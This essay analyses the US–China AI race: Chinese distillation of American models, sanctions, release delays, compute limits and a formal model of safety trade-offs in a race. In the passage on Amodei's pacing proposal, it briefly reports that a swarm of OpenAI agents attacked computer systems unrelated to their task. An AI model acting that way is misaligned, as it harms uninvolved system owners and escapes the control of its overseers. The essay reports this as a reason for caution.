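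Earlier that week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions, and China has strong ones available. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, which American industry needs and can't quickly replace. An economist quoted in the same article thought this would destroy the trade truce, so Beijing has reason to hold back. American officials who want to sanction Alibaba or Moonshot still have to consider that retaliation could hurt American factories.

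### How strong should the response be?

CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for exact measurements of how much distillation helps. Measuring this would mean training a Chinese model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS thinks the companies' behaviour is evidence enough, since they would hardly run such elaborate campaigns if they gained nothing from them. This shows that copying is worth more to the companies than it costs, but the benefit could still be modest because copying costs them little, especially if some of the accounts are paid for with stolen cards.

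Ryan Fedasiuk also wants strong measures, although he thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than people suppose. These views are compatible because even a modest benefit to a rival may be worth removing if the drawbacks are small. IAPS wants the government to treat distillation and access to chips as parts of one problem and to add specific ways to hold copiers accountable.

Nathan Lambert, Kevin Xu (who writes the newsletter Interconnected) and the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, are more worried about the side effects. They warn that a crackdown could harm open research and that much of the effort would be misplaced. Lambert's own team used distillation to make Olmo 3, which CNAS cites as a legitimate use of the technique. CNAS defines the offence narrowly, as unauthorised copying for a foreign adversary, to protect such work. But a classifier works only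 from the requests, and an academic who collects millions of answers can look much like a company that does so.

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (July 2026), Uren argued that the United States would not defeat the network of resellers and copiers. Anthropic's results three months later suggest he was too pessimistic about what providers can do on their own services, at least for a while. He may still be right about the network as a whole, since a copier needs only one badly protected provider.

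If ByteDance's founder is right that distillation gets in the way of real breakthroughs, a successful crackdown on it would set the other Chinese laboratories back now but could also make them stronger competitors later.

The providers' own defences are easy to justify even if distillation saves China only a month or two, because they cost little and the companies can relax them if they annoy too many customers. Full sanctions on Chinese laboratories could provoke retaliation far beyond AI, so justifying them would require stronger evidence that copying makes a large difference than anyone has published.

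### Keeping the best models private

A developer can completely protect a model from distillation by not letting outsiders use it. OpenAI has partly done this with GPT-6 Astra, offering the model's strongest hacking abilities only to a limited group, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction is meant to prevent misuse, but it also keeps copiers from collecting answers that draw on those abilities.

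The cost of delaying a release depends on whether the follower needs the leader's model to catch up. Suppose a model earns $500 million a month until a good free copy appears, six months after release. If the copier needs the model's answers, delaying the release by two months delays the copy too, and the developer still gets six months of sales. If the follower would have built an equally good model anyway, that model still appears on the original date, and the developer loses two months of sales, or $1 billion.

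A developer that waits alone to release its best model may also lose customers to an American competitor, and copiers can then query the competitor's model instead. Waiting works better if all the leading companies do it, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to withhold their best products. Waiting would also leave allied governments without the best American models, and the cut-off in June has already given them one reason to build their own.

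## If the leader slowed down, would the follower slow down too?

The usual argument against slowing AI development in the United States is that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Trump opposed slowing down for the same reason in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

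That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) had called for the industry to slow down and given two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would have enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

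Amodei wants evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The democracies' lead over China matters most if governments reach no such agreement. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that if the democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

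The United States is six or seven months ahead, only about half the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. He therefore also wants tighter chip controls, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. China seems unlikely to agree soon. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

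### Water-skiers and cyclists

mtslive's *America First* points out a tension in this debate. Some of the people who fear that China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese progress comes from copying public American models. If the second claim is right, slowing the American models might slow everyone, and no treaty would be needed. mtslive admits that this is speculation, and would like somebody to measure how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

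Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who depends on the boat, and suggests that they would slow down if America did and might not overtake even then. ChinaTalk instead uses a comparison with cycling, where a rider close behind another is sheltered from the wind and can keep up with much less effort. It uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from coming second.

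A towed skier has to slow down when the leader does, but a cyclist sheltering behind the leader can keep pedalling, and in real races often sprints past at the end. Chinese labs pay for their own pre-training and run their own reinforcement learning, so the cyclist is the better comparison. If the leader slowed down, their pace would depend on how fast they could progress without a leader to follow.

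### How much time could the leader buy?

At the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese labs are seven months behind American labs and would be 14 months behind without copying. If copying always closes half the distance between the American frontier and the level Chinese labs would have reached alone, a slowdown by American labs would also slow Chinese labs, because they would have less to copy.

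The table gives the remaining lead, in months of progress at today's pace, under three assumptions. In the last column, the leader has ended all copying and waited for the full 14-month gap to open before it slows down.

| Progress the leader gives up | Follower doesn't depend on the leader | Copying closes half the distance | Copying has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 months | 4 | 5.5 | 11 |
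| 7 months | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 10 months | Follower 3 ahead | 2 | 4 |
| 14 months | Follower 7 ahead | 0 | 0 |

Amodei's limit corresponds to the column for an independent follower, where a seven-month lead allows seven months of slowing. If the follower depends on the leader as much as assumed, the same lead allows 14 months.

Ending the copying first keeps the lead larger until the follower draws level, which still happens at 14 months. A government that insisted on staying at least four months ahead could give up six months of progress while copying continued, but ten if it had stopped. This supports the people who want to crack down on distillation before slowing down. But the full gap would take at least another seven months to open, and the follower could use that time to become more self-sufficient.

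The half-distance rule is only a convenient guess. It fits the estimate of today's gap, but nobody has seen how a follower responds when the leader slows down.

### Limits on compute or methods

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis discusses two ways the United States might act without China. The government could restrict what companies use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. Alternatively, companies could keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them.

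ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute or methods to take away a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving of compute sets a lab back 3.25 months. If American labs halved their compute and copying still closed half the distance, their lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. If they gave up three-quarters of their compute, the lead would fall to 3.25 months.

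Those calculations are for a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast on both sides. A cap that froze American compute would be much riskier. If Chinese compute doubled every year, a 16-fold American advantage would be gone in four years.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times China's compute is a bigger advantage for the US than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American lab could match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. If its lead began to disappear, it could speed up again.

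This works only if the limits are easy to lift. It also assumes that China's chips stay spread among competing companies, though Parrack himself lists a pooled Chinese effort as an objection. He adds that pacing might slow a lab less than it seems to, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The point is fair, but it rests on one company's bad year and doesn't show that a slower lab would have avoided all those delays.

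Limits on methods are harder to assess. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December Amodei was proposing legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Suppose an American law stopped labs from letting AI run research without close supervision. Chinese labs wouldn't have to obey it, and once their own models were good enough to do such research, they could speed up without answers from American models. The argument that followers depend on the leader is weakest here, because the restricted method could make a follower independent.

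### Holding models back before release

ChinaTalk does not count a delayed release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by when developers build AI above a given level of capability, not by when they sell it. A delay gives testers more time before the public can misuse a model, but it does not reduce the risk that a company loses control of a model it already uses for research.

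For the balance with China, though, delaying a model's release looks much safer than limiting compute. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in month 0 and releases it at once, and a Chinese lab matches it in month 7. If the American lab instead waits six months to release it, while still building at full speed and keeping the weights and methods secret, the Chinese lab may take longer to match it. How much longer depends on how much the Chinese lab needs to learn from the finished model.

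| How much a six-month delay holds up the follower | Chinese equivalent appears | Months after the American model was finished | Months after its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Month 7 | 7 | 1 |
| By three months | Month 10 | 10 | 4 |
| By the full six months | Month 13 | 13 | 7 |

The lead over the follower never falls below seven months, because the American lab keeps working. If the follower depends heavily on released models, the lead grows. ChinaTalk also concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

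The lead the public sees can shrink. If the Chinese lab needs nothing from the American model, its equivalent appears one month after the American release, and customers and politicians would conclude that China had nearly caught up. If the lab also published the weights, the extra testing would have kept a dangerous capability off the market only briefly. The American companies would also lose sales while they waited, though ChinaTalk doubts that all that revenue would go to Chinese labs.

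The example assumes that American labs currently release a model as soon as they finish it. ChinaTalk thinks they already wait about two months longer than Chinese labs do, which would add about two months to the lead in every row.

### Ways the dependence could break

A follower that can no longer distill the leader's models may learn to do without them. Interconnected expects delayed or gated American releases to cause only a temporary setback. It argues that laboratories inside large technology companies can train on data from their parent companies' users, and that a Chinese industry selling expert data would grow quickly once there was demand. It also noted that Anthropic had not caught those laboratories distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, so the big companies may rely on American models' answers more than Interconnected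 supposed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* also doesn't expect much of a setback.

A temporary setback for the follower may be enough if the leader's slowdown is short. A Chinese lab that took six months to replace Claude's answers would gain little from a six-month American slowdown, but it would be working independently for most of a two-year one. The length matters even more because of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to accept being one or two years behind while spending about ten years catching up in chip production. A short American slowdown wouldn't interfere with that plan, but a very long one would help it.

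The follower could also switch to distilling another company's model, so the limits would have to cover every American company near the frontier. Models from other countries are less of a problem because the best ones are mostly Chinese. Chinese labs already distil from each other, but copying a model at their own level doesn't take them past it.

Methods can spread even when a follower has none of the leading model's answers to copy. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each era a leading lab made a new advance, and the others worked out what it had done and closed the gap. If that pattern holds, a leader that stops making new advances will lose its lead even to a follower that depends on it completely, because the follower needs only to finish copying what already exists.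 Such a follower could therefore catch up with the leader even if its dependence kept it from overtaking.

Finally, someone could steal a model that the leader was holding back. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take the weights or the algorithmic secrets overnight. A long delay before release makes theft more attractive, because copiers have no other way to get the model. Parrack counts the risk of theft as a reason for pacing, since labs need time to improve their security, but it's also a reason to improve security before relying on a delay.

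Copying might continue for some time even if providers tried to stop it. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. The access that providers struggle to close off also keeps followers dependent. Hindustan Times therefore suggests that American labs may come to regret closing it, and Interconnected once proposed that allowing some distillation might be a good way to keep a competitor behind.

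### When is a lead large enough?

In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers considering pacing should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, rather than how large it is now. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage.

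The table of remaining leads supports them. The first two columns start with the same seven-month gap, yet the leader can give up twice as much progress in one as in the other. However, the follower's homegrown progress is hard to separate from the progress that depends on the leader. A technique that Chinese engineers learned from an American paper last year is now part of what they know, and cutting them off won't take it away. Chips are easier to trace, and Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has told analysts the new restrictions will slow the training of its models. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of chips, so homegrown progress may not slow for a while.

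Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that better measurement would settle the matter. She thinks the demand for a larger lead, from people in Washington who couldn't tell her how large was enough, comes from anxiety about China in general, which several misleading comparisons sustain:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the extra power into useful computing.
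- Prominent researchers have gone home to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.
- China supposedly has more data. But only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, companies there seldom share what they collect, and recent gains depend on specialised post-training data that China's young data industry doesn't yet supply well.

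Her case is strong for electricity and data, which are unlikely to change who leads within a year or two. It is weaker for adoption, because a country can gain power by using slightly worse models more widely.

A government could try to answer Qian by promising in advance to continue the slowdown as long as its measured lead stayed above a set threshold, such as four months. It would also need to decide in advance how to measure the lead. Estimates of the 2026 lead range from three months to ten, so someone who wanted to end the slowdown could probably find a measurement that justified it.

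### A model of caution in a race

Amodei's claim that caution depends on the lead has a mathematical counterpart in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

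A team that wins safely gets 1, and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. Losing to a safe winner is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as winning when e is 0.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. It is better off losing if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore be as careful as:

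s = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so diplomacy that reduces enmity is useful even without a treaty.

Less intuitively, *Racing to the precipice* concludes that danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the lead averages a third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. Adding a third team raises these figures to 67% and 75%. A team that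 doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut precautions, because the cut will often make no difference to who wins. When two teams know they are nearly level, a small cut decides the race.

AI companies are closer to the informed case, because evaluators usually test a new AI model within days and publish its scores. But the theoretical model covers only knowledge of capabilities and leaves out agreements between teams. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would mainly check precautions, and knowing about each other's precautions could help rivals keep an agreement to be careful. The theoretical model also has only one round and one prize, so a team can't respond to a rival's slowdown or regain a lost lead.

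For the question of copying, the model's most important simplification is that each team's capability is fixed, so a careful leader slows only itself. Suppose instead that the follower lost half a unit of capability for every unit of caution the leader chose. At an enmity of 1, a lead of Δ would then allow the leader a safety level of 2Δ, twice as high as before. With a lead of 0.3, the safety level would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.
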